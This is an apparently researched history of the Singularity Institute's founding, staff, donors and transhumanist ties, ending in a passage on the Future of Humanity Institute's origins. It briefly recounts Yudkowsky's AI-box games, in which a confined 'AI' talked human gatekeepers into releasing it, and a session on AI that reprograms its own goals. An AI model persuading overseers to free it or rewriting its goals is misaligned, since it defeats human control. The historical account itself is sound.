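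Atkins took the Extropian label seriously. The argument had begun because he thought the other writer, who had chosen to live on a small income, was claiming to be an Extropian. The writer replied that they had never claimed to be one and had joined because many of the ideas were interesting. Atkins called his fiancée "a fellow Extropian". He also shared some of the movement's distrust of government. He was trying to limit his taxes, and thought more money would make it easier to leave the country if he got fed up with its rulers.

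His fiancée was Sabine Stoeckel, from Germany, whom he had met on the list in December 1998. After they married, Sabine Atkins (2000) introduced herself to the list in *Introducing another Atkins*, posted that September. She was 30, a foreign-language correspondent moving into web development. She had subscribed since the end of 1998 but had been "just a lurker", apart from a very few posts under her maiden name. Her signature listed her as a director of the Singularity Institute and a member of the Extropy Institute, the German transhumanist group DE:Trans and the Cryonics Institute, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.

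Sabine Atkins sent fewer messages than almost anyone else on the list, and those she sent before 2000 are not under her married name. Yet she was a formal member of the movement's central organization. Her signature from two months after the founding shows that she was a member, but not when she joined. Only her subscription to the list certainly came before the founding.

### The Foresight gathering of May 2000

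The three founders discussed starting an organization at a gathering for the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates in Palo Alto on 19–21 May 2000. Grigg (2000) forwarded a notice of the event to the Extropians list in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute*. The notice gave the theme as "Confronting Singularity" and listed Drexler, Minsky, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the publisher Tim O'Reilly among those coming. Grigg expected Yudkowsky to go, but lamented that he himself was poor and lived in Alaska. Anyone with an internet connection could read the Extropians list, but the people who met in Palo Alto could afford to be there, which made the gathering a better place to plan an organization that would need donors.

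Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* for the gathering. He described it on the Foresight Institute's news page as a discussion of how to build a general intelligence, including one that could understand and rewrite its own source code. He also led a session on his plan for reaching the Singularity, probably at the same gathering. Sabine Atkins later recalled seeing another member of the list there, but did not give the place or date.

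The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists a session called "Assessing the Risks of Run-Away AI", led by Peter Voss rather than by one of the founders. Participants were to assume that human-level AI was likely within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident, and that it would be able to redesign itself and reprogram its main goals. The founders therefore had an opportunity to talk about safety that weekend, but the programme does not show whether they did, or whether safety was why they wanted an institute.

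### What the founders wanted to do

Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, wrote in a 2012 history that the founders had discussed an organization specializing in AI safety at the gathering. A Wikipedia article copied to a blog in November 2005, under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), says they founded the institute after long talks about the "great risk and opportunity" of smarter-than-human intelligence. Other accounts say the aim was to speed AI up. The founders' writings from 2000 support these other accounts much better, with one important qualification about extinction.

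Yudkowsky proposed a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute seven months before it existed. He announced the proposal to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he planned to create a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

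Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared human extinction. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, since people would use it in war, and that a superintelligent machine could prevent this. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. Risk was therefore central to the plan, with AI as the proposed solution. The institute would pay for a first prototype and the final project, starting with one or two full-time developers. He hoped to get most of the long-term funding from Silicon Valley millionaires.

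Yudkowsky treated public caution about AI largely as an obstacle. He wanted his allies to be ready to oppose regulation of AI development, or to evade it if that failed, and mentioned Australia and China as places where the project could move. His easiest path to the Singularity included "no interference from politicians". Someone who believed that a badly designed AI might destroy humanity would have had an obvious reason to want politicians to interfere in at least some cases.

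After the founding, he marked much of the plan as obsolete. He no longer expected to need a whole AI industry or an open-source project, because he now thought a private research team could build a seed AI with fewer resources. He announced these changes of method in a note that did not alter the goal.

In September 2000, Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to research the coming Singularity and develop ways to deal with the growth of machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Brian Atkins (2000), signing as the institute's director, quoted the exchange in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* and added only that the futurist John Smart was working on the "other stuff", such as conferences and studies of the Singularity. Yudkowsky had thus rejected a description fairly close to a safety organization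 within weeks of the institute's founding.

In January 2001, another member of the mailing list asked for evidence of real progress. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* that the institute's next steps were to obtain tax exemption, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to use, find money and engineers, and start work. He thought he already knew how to build the AI on a cluster of linked computers. None of the steps he listed required the team to show that the design was safe.

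The institute's tax filings give some support to Muehlhauser's version. According to Timelines, the organization's stated purpose on its Form 990, the annual return of a US nonprofit, was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" from 2000 to 2006. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a benevolent AI. He had already written about friendly superintelligence in the 2000 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, so his concern with it predates the filings. But nonprofits file the form after the year it covers, so the wording for 2000 probably dates from 2001, when he was writing a book-length study of Friendly AI.

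Together, these documents show that the three founders meant to build a benevolent superintelligence soon. They also worried about extinction, mainly from nanotechnology. It would be misleading to describe their aim as "an organization for AI safety", and just as misleading to say that they cared about progress and gave no thought to catastrophe.

The later tax filings help explain how safety entered the story of the founding. In 2007 the Singularity Institute's mission changed to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and building a research community. In 2010 the institute added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. In 2011 it said it existed to ensure that advanced machine intelligence had beneficial effects. From 2013 its main purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, and building such an intelligence had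 become the fourth activity on its list, to be done "as necessary".

Muehlhauser wrote his history during this change and described the founders' plans in the institute's newer terms. He may not have meant to mislead anyone. He had not been at the gathering, and by 2012 the colleague best able to tell him about it had spent years working on the dangers of AI. The 2005 encyclopedia article shows that the rewriting had already begun five years after Yudkowsky's answer to Vita-More.

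### The first staff and advisers

For its first few years the institute had one full-time employee, Yudkowsky. Tyler Emerson, whose field was nonprofit management and fundraising, joined him in 2004. According to *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, Emerson's appointment as executive director was announced on 4 March and Michael Anissimov's as advocacy director on 7 April (Emerson, 2004). Anissimov had been an active volunteer for two years.

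Both men had posted to Yudkowsky's SL4 list before their appointments. In *The World's First Singularity Conference*, Emerson (2003) advertised a meeting at Stanford from an email address that began "trans_humanism". The address suggests an interest in transhumanism, but it doesn't show that he belonged to any organization. In *Re: Towards Human-level AI*, Anissimov (2004) asked whether anyone on the list was going to a lecture by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. On the evidence of one message each, both men count as readers of the list, though Anissimov's volunteering makes it likely that he took a larger part.

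The evidence for the other appointments is weaker. Only the 2005 encyclopedia article gives dates for them. According to the article, the British software engineer Michael Wilson became an associate researcher on 1 June 2004, Bostrom and Christine Peterson joined a new advisory board on 14 October, and Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to stop ageing, followed later that year. Muehlhauser's history also names Bostrom and Peterson as advisers whom Emerson brought in. The rest should stay provisional until somebody confirms it on an archived page from the institute. Emerson's bulletin records a $200 gift from a Michael Wilson that spring, but the name is too common to show that he was the same man.

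Both confirmed advisers have documented earlier affiliations. Emerson listed Bostrom as chair of the World Transhumanist Association in May 2004, and a Foresight Institute programme from 2000 lists Peterson as the institute's president.

| Name | Role and year | Earlier tie | Grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder and research fellow, 2000 | Extropians list from 1996 | Regular poster | Yudkowsky, 1996 |
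| Brian Atkins | Co-founder and director, 2000 | Extropians list by December 1998; donor to the Extropy Institute | Subscriber, also a donor | Brian Atkins, June 2000 |
| Sabine Atkins | Co-founder and director, 2000 | Extropians list from late 1998; Extropy Institute member by September 2000 | Subscriber before the founding, paying member soon after it at the latest | Sabine Atkins, September 2000 |
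| Tyler Emerson | Executive director, 2004 | SL4 in 2003 | Reader of SL4; Extropians list not searched | Emerson, 2003; Emerson, 2004 |
| Michael Anissimov | Advocacy director, 2004 | SL4 by March 2004 | Reader of SL4; Extropians list not searched | Anissimov, 2004; Emerson, 2004 |
| Michael Wilson | Associate researcher, 2004 (provisional) | None established | Not searched | *Yudkowsky*, 2005 encyclopedia copy |
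| Nick Bostrom | Adviser, 2004 | World Transhumanist Association from 1998 | Officer | Emerson, 2004; *Yudkowsky*, 2005 copy |
| Christine Peterson | Adviser, 2004 | Foresight Institute from 1986 | Officer of Foresight; Extropians list not searched | Foresight Institute, 2000; *Yudkowsky*, 2005 copy |
| Ray Kurzweil | Adviser, 2004 (provisional) | None established | Not searched | *Yudkowsky*, 2005 copy |
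| Aubrey de Grey | Adviser, 2004 (provisional) | None established | Not searched | *Yudkowsky*, 2005 copy |

The roster excludes Christian Rovner, who became volunteer coordinator in 2002, and Dmitriy Myshkin, who led work on a programming language called Flare, unless there is evidence that the institute paid them.

Four of the ten people (40%) had a documented tie to the Extropians list, the Extropy Institute or the World Transhumanist Association before they took up their roles. This is a minimum. The true number for these three transhumanist bodies could be as high as ten, because nobody has searched for the other six people's messages. Counting Peterson's tie to Foresight raises the total to five, and counting posts to SL4 raises it to seven. Leaving out the advisers changes the original count to three out of six. Also leaving out Wilson, whose appointment is sourced only to the encyclopedia,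 makes it three out of five.

All three founders came from the Extropians list, but none of the three people appointed to the staff in 2004 has an established tie to it. Emerson and Anissimov were both on Yudkowsky's own list by then. This is consistent with the institute starting among the Extropians and later recruiting from an audience it had built. However, three appointees are too few to show a trend, and a search of the older archive could still find messages from any of the three.

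The institute had little money. The bulletin lists $8,600 in gifts for March and April 2004, apart from monthly donations, and $7,000 of that came from one donor, Edwin Evans. Monthly donors had pledged another $280 a month in total. The institute was also looking for people to match up to $10,000 in donations towards what Emerson called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. According to the encyclopedia, most donors were transhumanists and futurists. *Singularity Institute* (2011) gives much the same account of the early years, but it is a later copy of the same article and so not an independent source. A list of donors' names also does not show what the donors believed.

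The institute still had active ties to organized transhumanism in 2004, when it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in Toronto. Bostrom, Vita-More and de Grey were due to speak there.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky dates his first serious doubts about technology to 1997 or 1998. Other enthusiasts argued that people could easily defend themselves against hostile nanotechnology, perhaps with walls of a diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage over defenders since 1945. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that all intelligent life on Earth might be at risk.

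He kept his plan to build AI but found a new reason for it. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he recalls deciding to "run full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. In 2008 he regarded this as a failure of reasoning, because he had not rethought the conclusions he had reached before he knew about the danger. People often tidy up their past views in essays like this one, but the *Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 2000, contains the same argument. Some critics suspect that the early institute fitted its reasons to its conclusions, and its main researcher has admitted doing so in this period.

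Building AI quickly made sense as a defence only if the AI could be trusted. In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". According to Timelines, he realized sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If high intelligence does not bring good goals, an AI built before nanotechnology may be just as deadly, and racing to build it leaves less time to get its goals right.

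The change was gradual, and in these years he worked both on building AI and on making it safe. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need and analysed how its psychology might differ from a human's. The institute released the study in June 2001 and five weeks later launched Flare, the programming language meant to help build the AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played an AI confined to a computer, each time in a text conversation with a volunteer who could let it out. Both volunteers did. Two such games prove little about real machines, but they suggest that he had begun to doubt whether people could safely keep one confined.

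By 2003 the institute had cancelled Flare. According to the encyclopedia article, its analysts had come to see a new language as a sign that they did not understand the theory behind AI. In May 2004 Emerson wrote in the bulletin that the institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had been "proven that the net result will be a positive one". Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI had to be advanced enough before programming could responsibly begin. The January 2001 list of steps did not include this condition.

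Even the attitude to faster computers had changed. In 1996 Yudkowsky had cited Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, as a reason to expect a wonderful future within thirty years. The 2004 bulletin advertised a page explaining why Moore's law was "no friend to Friendly AI research". Cheaper computing would make it easier for somebody to build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

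The reversal was incomplete. In the same bulletin, Emerson advised readers who wanted to accelerate the Singularity to accelerate AI, and those who wanted to protect it to work on Friendly AI. The institute was recruiting programmers and still intended to build the world's first artificial general intelligence itself. It now planned to wait until it had a proof, whereas four years earlier it had planned to build the machine as soon as it could.

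This history is a problem for anyone who explains views about AI risk by past membership. Yudkowsky had been on the Extropians list when he wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and he had the same background when he later wanted to wait, so that background cannot by itself explain the change. He also changed his mind without leaving his circle. Emerson's bulletin went out on SL4, where people had been reading Yudkowsky's plans since 2000.

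A critic could object that much of the older picture survived, and the documents support this. In both 2000 and 2004, Yudkowsky's institute expected a machine that would improve itself to superhuman intelligence, thought the outcome would decide humanity's future, and believed that a small private team could build such a machine. Yudkowsky argued out much of that picture on the Extropians list, so his membership may help explain why he thought superintelligence was the most important subject in the world, but it does much less to explain why he came to fear it. Brian and Sabine Atkins's emails from 2000 are too early to show whether they went through the same change.

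## Singularity Institute recruits and donors, 2006 to 2014, and the software industry

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". According to Timelines, he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. Emerson took the director's job within a year. The book became several years of blog posts, which reached at least some people that futurist mailing lists had not.

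The three founders had all come from one mailing list. After 2006 the institute also had a wealthy donor, an annual conference and a blog audience, so it no longer had to recruit from among Yudkowsky's correspondents. It is harder to tell whether it stopped doing so, because there is still little biographical information about most of its recruits.

### A conference, a blog and a fellowship

In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it was among software companies and their investors. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 and held the event every year until 2012. Muehlhauser later credited the Summits with much of the institute's access to business, academic and cultural elites. When Singularity University bought the event in December 2012, Joshua Fox welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been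 "off-topic" for the institute. The Summit may have helped the institute find donors more than researchers, since there is no record that any of the nine recruits discussed below first met the institute there.

Less Wrong was more directly useful for recruiting. In its review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called the site "a key venue" for recruitment and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first discovered the institute there. The Visiting Fellows Program, which began that year, brought in groups of researchers for one to three months, which let the institute try people out before hiring them. But the institute was praising its own website, and its statement was about visiting fellows, not permanent staff.

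### Nine recruits

The nine people considered here are the best-known recruits of the period, not a complete staff list. Three of them, Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc, worked with Yudkowsky at various times between 2005 and 2007 on the mathematics of self-improving AI. One of their problems came from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a formal system can prove its own reliability. A machine that rewrites itself needs some basis for relying on its successor's reasoning, and the theorem rules out the most obvious one.

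They published almost none of this work, partly to avoid speeding up AI without matching progress on safety. People with their interests might have come through university mathematics or competitions, but their education, earlier jobs and first contact with the institute still need research. It is also unclear whether the institute paid them, so their inclusion on the roster is provisional.

Michael Vassar, who became president in early 2009, is the recruit who most resembles the founders. He described his career in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), though the surviving copy uses the institute's later name, so someone has edited it since. Vassar had a first degree in biochemistry and an MBA from Drexel University. He had worked in several laboratories, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for Aon, and with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan. His most recent job was at SirGroovy.com,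 an online music-licensing company he had founded.

Vassar had supported the institute since it began. He had also taken part in SL4, Overcoming Bias, the Foresight Institute's conferences and Transvision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual meeting, so it would be wrong to classify him as a recruit from the Overcoming Bias blog. By then he had been interested in dangerous technology for more than ten years and had co-written an analysis of the risks of molecular manufacturing. He moved in transhumanist circles and worried about safety at the same time.

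In the same letter, Vassar named Anna Salamon among the people behind a software tool that combined a user's forecasts about technology and exposed contradictions between them. The group had finished the tool's content and algorithms by February 2009, the month Less Wrong opened, so she cannot have first met the institute through that site. She may have come through Overcoming Bias or by another route. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar 2016) lists her as executive director and cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Her education and earlier jobs still need to be researched.

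In August 2005, Carl Shulman played the human gatekeeper in the third of Yudkowsky's games about a confined AI, and let the AI out. Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* has him writing on Overcoming Bias from December 2006, a month after it opened. He must therefore have found Yudkowsky some way other than the blog, but nothing yet shows how. World Transformed lists his background as a philosophy degree from Harvard, study at New York University's law school, and jobs at the law firm Reed Smith and the hedge fund Clarium Capital.

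Shulman's later career connects the institute to effective altruism. He was director of careers research at 80,000 Hours in early 2012. By February 2021, according to EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*, he was a research associate at FHI and an adviser to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Luke Muehlhauser grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost his faith and started Common Sense Atheism, a blog that explained academic philosophy and criticized poor thinking by both believers and atheists. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that his interest in rationality led him to Less Wrong around mid-2010. There he read a 1965 paragraph by the statistician I. J. Good.

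Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Muehlhauser looked for counterarguments for a week and then accepted the conclusion as likely, provided that science kept advancing. Reading David Hume and the moral psychologist Joshua Greene had already led him to believe that an arbitrary AI would almost certainly not share human values. He spent the next month reading nearly everything Yudkowsky had written, won a visiting fellowship, left his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley. He started as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He held the post until 2015, when Nate Soares succeeded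 him.

In 2012 Muehlhauser said he had read Good's paragraph before he knew what "transhumanism" or "the Singularity" was. If he remembered correctly, an earlier commitment to transhumanism can't explain why the argument convinced him. But as director he had an interest in showing that argument alone could win over an outsider, and his account covers only his own conversion. Good's argument is 26 years older than the Extropians list, but Muehlhauser read it on a site Yudkowsky had founded and then learned the rest of the subject largely from Yudkowsky.

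Two months after becoming director, Muehlhauser listed some points on which he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel seemed to agree (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). They included the transhumanist views that the right technology could prevent involuntary death and that people could enhance themselves by merging with machines. When he first held these views is unknown, but if it was after 2010, his concern about AI came before his transhumanism.

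Muehlhauser himself noted that a critic could offer another explanation, that someone raised to expect the return of Christ had lost one cosmic mission and found a replacement. He accepted parts of this, including that "epic" things attract him, but did not recall feeling that Christ's return was imminent.

According to a later Singularity Institute staff page, Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined. He was the main author of most of the institute's technical research agenda, including the 2014 overview document. His old job does not explain how he found the institute. That still needs research, as do even the basic facts about Louie Helm.

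| Name | Role and year | Education and earlier work | Earlier transhumanist tie | Grade | First documented contact | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello Herreshoff | Researcher at times in 2005–2007, and in 2009 (provisional) | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Work with Yudkowsky by 2007 | Muehlhauser, 2012 |
| Nick Hay | Researcher at times in 2005–2007 (provisional) | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Work with Yudkowsky by 2007 | Muehlhauser, 2012 |
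| Peter de Blanc | Researcher at times in 2005–2007 (provisional) | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Work with Yudkowsky by 2007 | Muehlhauser, 2012 |
| Michael Vassar | President, 2009 | Biochemistry degree, MBA; laboratories, Aon, SirGroovy.com | Transvision; also Foresight conferences and SL4 | Reader or participant, by his own account | Supporter from the founding | MIRI, 2009 |
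| Anna Salamon | Researcher by February 2009 | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Forecasting tool, before Less Wrong opened | MIRI, 2009 |
| Carl Shulman | Research fellow, starting year not established | Harvard philosophy, law school; Reed Smith, Clarium Capital | None established | Not searched | Game with Yudkowsky, August 2005 | World Transformed; Timelines |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Intern, then executive director, 2011 | Education not searched; atheism blog, unnamed job in Los Angeles | None before 2010, by his own account | Archives not searched | Less Wrong, about mid-2010 | Facing the Intelligence Explosion |
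| Louie Helm | Not established | Not searched | None established | Not searched | Not searched | None yet |
| Nate Soares | Researcher by 2014 | Education not searched; Google | None established | Not searched | Not searched | Singularity Institute |

Of the nine, only Vassar is documented as having come through transhumanist forums, and only Muehlhauser through Less Wrong. Salamon, Shulman and the three mathematicians arrived too early to have come through Less Wrong, though Helm and Soares could have. None of the nine is known to have come through a mathematics competition or a software job. The institute may have been right that Less Wrong supplied its visiting fellows, but Muehlhauser is the only documented case among the staff considered here.

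### The backward share after 2006

One of the nine recruits (11%), Vassar, has a documented earlier tie to the Extropians list, the Extropy Institute or the World Transhumanist Association. Among the institute's first people, up to 2004, the share was 4 of 10 (40%), or 3 of 6 (50%) without the advisers. The figure without advisers is the better comparison, because all nine later recruits were researchers or executives. Counting Foresight and SL4 as well raises the earlier group to 7 of 10 but leaves the later one at 1 of 9, because Vassar is also the only recruit with documented ties to them.

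The share of recruits with an earlier tie appears to have fallen from the documented 50% among the first staff, but this is not established. Muehlhauser is the only recruit whose own account rules out an earlier tie, and seven others still need to be checked, so the true share could be anything from 1 of 9 to 8 of 9 (89%). If four of those seven had posted to the Extropians list, the share would be 5 of 9 (56%), higher than among the first staff. The most likely four are Shulman and the three mathematicians, who all knew Yudkowsky before Less Wrong existed.

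The share also depends on who is counted. If the three mathematicians are left out until there is evidence that the institute paid them, it is 1 of 6 (17%). A full roster would include Amy Willey Labenz, an intern who uncovered an embezzlement in 2009 and became chief compliance officer partly as a result; Goertzel, director of research from 2007 to 2010; and the donor Peter Thiel, who became a formal adviser in February 2006.

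Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that Goertzel and Thiel had both posted to the early online discussions of AI, but he did not say when or on which lists. If both were on the Extropians list before they took up their roles, the overall share would be 3 of 12 people (25%). All these figures are below the founders' 40%, but they are minimums, and a few hours of searching the archive could raise them.

### Software companies as employers and as a source of money

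Few of the institute's nine recruits appear to have come from software jobs. Soares is the only one known to have been a software engineer. Vassar's company licensed music over the internet, and Shulman had worked in law and finance.

The institute's financial tie to the software industry is much stronger and goes back to Brian Atkins, who sold a web-hosting company before he helped start the institute. In 2008, Google's Summer of Code programme paid for 11 interns to work on OpenCog, an AI project that the institute supported. Two of the best-known donors of the period also made their money in software. Thiel co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn helped program Skype.

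Muehlhauser dated Thiel's first gift of $100,000 to February 2006 and thought that "the Singularity Institute as we know it today" began with it. According to Timelines, Thiel offered to match other people's donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, and the institute reached the limit. Including the matching money, it raised about $200,000 in those two months, about 23 times what it received in one-off gifts in March and April 2004.

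A bigger appeal followed in May 2007, with a target of $400,000 in matched donations. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) names Thiel as its backer, but the institute thanked several "matching fund donors", and Vassar later said he had played a major role in arranging the funds, so it is uncertain how much of the match came from Thiel. The life-extension blog Fight Aging! also reported the appeal, in *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, and said that Kurzweil was joining the board. The institute was still raising money among people who hoped to defeat ageing, even though its largest gifts now came from the technology business. It remained a small organization, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, which was more than Thiel's first gift.

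Showing that transhumanism led Thiel to the institute would require a tie between him and transhumanism from before 20 December 2005, when the first appeal opened. The only possible tie found so far is Muehlhauser's statement that Thiel had posted to the early mailing lists. Muehlhauser came to the subject in 2010, so he learned this from other people or from an archive. Searching the lists by sender could settle whether Thiel posted, as it could for Minsky and Kurzweil.

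Thiel's other gifts show his sympathies more clearly, but none is known to predate his first offer to the institute. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview conducted between sessions of a Singularity Summit, reports that he pledged $3.5 million in 2006 to match donations to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds anti-ageing research. The pledge was 35 times his first offer to the institute, and life extension is a central transhumanist cause. The year alone does not show which pledge came first.

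Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* describes a fundraiser Thiel later held for eight organizations. They included the Singularity Institute, the Foresight Institute and Humanity Plus (the renamed World Transhumanist Association), but also the Santa Fe Institute and the X Prize Foundation, which have no particular connection with transhumanism. Thiel was therefore helping to fund organized transhumanism after he began giving to AI work, but whether he belonged to it before then remains open.

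Thiel was also connected to the institute's staff through Shulman, who had once worked at Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital. Cato Unbound's *Peter Thiel* identifies Thiel as the fund's president. Shulman knew Yudkowsky four months before Thiel's first appeal opened, but without the dates of the Clarium job, it is unclear whether he got that job through the institute or his institute post through Clarium.

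Tallinn's support is on record from December 2010, when he and Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000 over one month. Evans had been the largest one-off donor in the spring of 2004. Tallinn took an active interest in how the institute worked, and in May and June 2011 he corresponded about it with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that declined to recommend the institute a year later. Tallinn's earlier affiliations still need a search, so his entry should read "not searched".

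Several of the larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010. They may also have had transhumanist ties, but a reader could find the institute through the story without having heard of the Extropians.

### Less Wrong's readers and the question of inheritance

Yvain's *Survey Results* (2009), *2011 Survey Results* and *2014 Survey Results* give some idea of the pool of Less Wrong readers from which the institute could recruit. None reports how many readers called themselves transhumanists. The closest substitute is the number who had signed up for cryonics.

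| Year | Respondents | Reading since Overcoming Bias | Working or trained in computing, including AI | Libertarian | Signed up for cryonics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Not reported | Not reported | 62 (37%) | 3 (2%) |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 302 (28%) | 409 (38%) | 352 (32%) | 47 (4%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 210 (14%) | 625 (42%) | 379 (25%) | 64 (4%) |

The respondents were volunteers, and many only read the site. In 2011 the organizers could confirm that 519 of the 1,090 had ever posted. The job categories also changed between surveys, so the small rise in computing may not be real. Still, roughly two in five respondents were in computing in both years, a far larger share than among the nine recruits. Most of these respondents had ordinary computing jobs, not jobs in AI. In 2011 only 43 respondents worked in AI, and 39 were philosophers.

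Over time, fewer readers had a connection to the old circle. The share who had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias halved in three years. In 2011, 196 respondents said they had arrived through the Harry Potter story. Of the 134 who named the blog that had referred them, 18 named Muehlhauser's blog Common Sense Atheism, more than named any other. He had brought some of his own readers with him, which supports his account of where he had come from. Libertarians, who had been prominent among the Extropians, fell from 37% to 25% of respondents. One reader who analysed the 2011 answers found that longer-standing members were more likely to be libertarian, and guessed that Overcoming Bias had attracted more libertarians.

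Most readers did not share the institute's main worry either. When asked in 2011 which catastrophe they feared most, 180 respondents (17%) chose AI, slightly fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. In 2014 the share was 16%. With opinion this divided, the readership was hardly a sect, though it was a far better place to look for recruits than the general public.

Some transhumanist beliefs did go together with support for the institute, but only weakly. The 2014 respondents rated their agreement with its mission from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with how likely they thought it was that someone alive today would reach the age of 1,000, and 0.22 with belief that cryonics would work. The blog could have persuaded readers both to hold these beliefs and to support the institute, or attracted people who already did both.

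If the blog had been passing on transhumanism, belief in transhumanism should have grown with exposure to the blog. The survey results are mixed. In 2009, the people who had read the most were more likely to think cryonics would work. In 2011, the most committed members were less likely to think so, yet more likely to have signed up or to be considering it. Commitment to the site may have made them more willing to take a long shot that they understood better.

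Reading a blog started by former Extropians does not make someone affiliated with the Extropians. Reading is the weakest tie on the scale even when the person read the Extropians' own list, and a Less Wrong reader was one step further away. If reading were enough, all 1,503 respondents to the 2014 survey would count as descendants, including those who came for the Harry Potter story, and the label would no longer distinguish anyone. Muehlhauser's entry should record that he came through an institution and a set of arguments that a former Extropian had built, but not that he was a member or shared the movement's politics.

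A critic can reply that newcomers may absorb a founder's assumptions without knowing where they came from, and the surveys support this on one point. Yvain reported that of the 114 readers who had an opinion about the Singularity in 2009, 85 favoured Yudkowsky's version, in which an AI improves itself very quickly, and 29 favoured Hanson's, in which the change is more gradual. Yudkowsky and Hanson had taken part in the same discussion of the subject on the Extropians list in 1998, and Yvain reported no third version.

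## The Future of Humanity Institute: transhumanist founders inside a university

Bostrom had been on the Extropians list with the founders of the Singularity Institute, and his institute eventually took up AI risk as theirs had. But Yudkowsky had no degree and lived on money from a donor he knew through the list, while Bostrom had a doctorate, a fellowship at Oxford and, from 2005, a small part of what was then the largest gift in the university's history. In return, the university had a say in whom he hired and what they studied. FHI therefore shows how many people from a founder's old circle could join him at an institution he did not control.

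### Bostrom's two careers

Bostrom became a transhumanist while he was a student. Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* takes most of the dates of Bostrom's university career from his CV.

| Years | University career | Transhumanism and the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | Gothenburg: philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI | None established |
| 1994–1996 | Stockholm: master's degree in philosophy and physics | Joined the Extropians list in 1995 |
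| 1996 | King's College London: astrophysics and computational neuroscience | None established |
| 1996–2000 | London School of Economics: doctorate in philosophy | Paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive, 1997; co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, 1998 |
| 2000–2002 | Yale: lecturer | Helped to reorganize the association, 2001; article on existential risk, 2002 |
| 2003–2005 | Oxford: postdoctoral fellow of the British Academy | Chair of the association in 2004; history of transhumanism, April 2005 |

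Some of Bostrom's work belonged to both his academic and transhumanist careers. On 30 August 1998 he registered web addresses for one site on the anthropic principle and another on future studies. The first dealt with a problem in probability theory: evidence can mislead people who could only have collected it under certain conditions. Humanity's survival so far, for instance, is weak evidence about the odds of a catastrophe that would have left nobody to notice it. Philosophers can study this problem without caring about transhumanism, but at FHI Bostrom applied his work on it to estimating the risk of extinction.

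Bostrom moved to Oxford in 2003, shortly before the gift. Ough wrote in a magazine article that he was there by 2001, but *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a chapter of a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, changes this to 2003. The later date agrees with Bostrom's CV and with his recollection that he was teaching at Yale in 2001.

Bostrom was open about his transhumanism when he reached Oxford. He still chaired the association in May 2004, and he published his history of the movement two months before FHI opened.

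### Savulescu, Martin and the money

Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher who worked on human enhancement, told Bostrom that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office, which looks after donors. In Ough's view, Bostrom could take this chance only because he belonged to the philosophy faculty.

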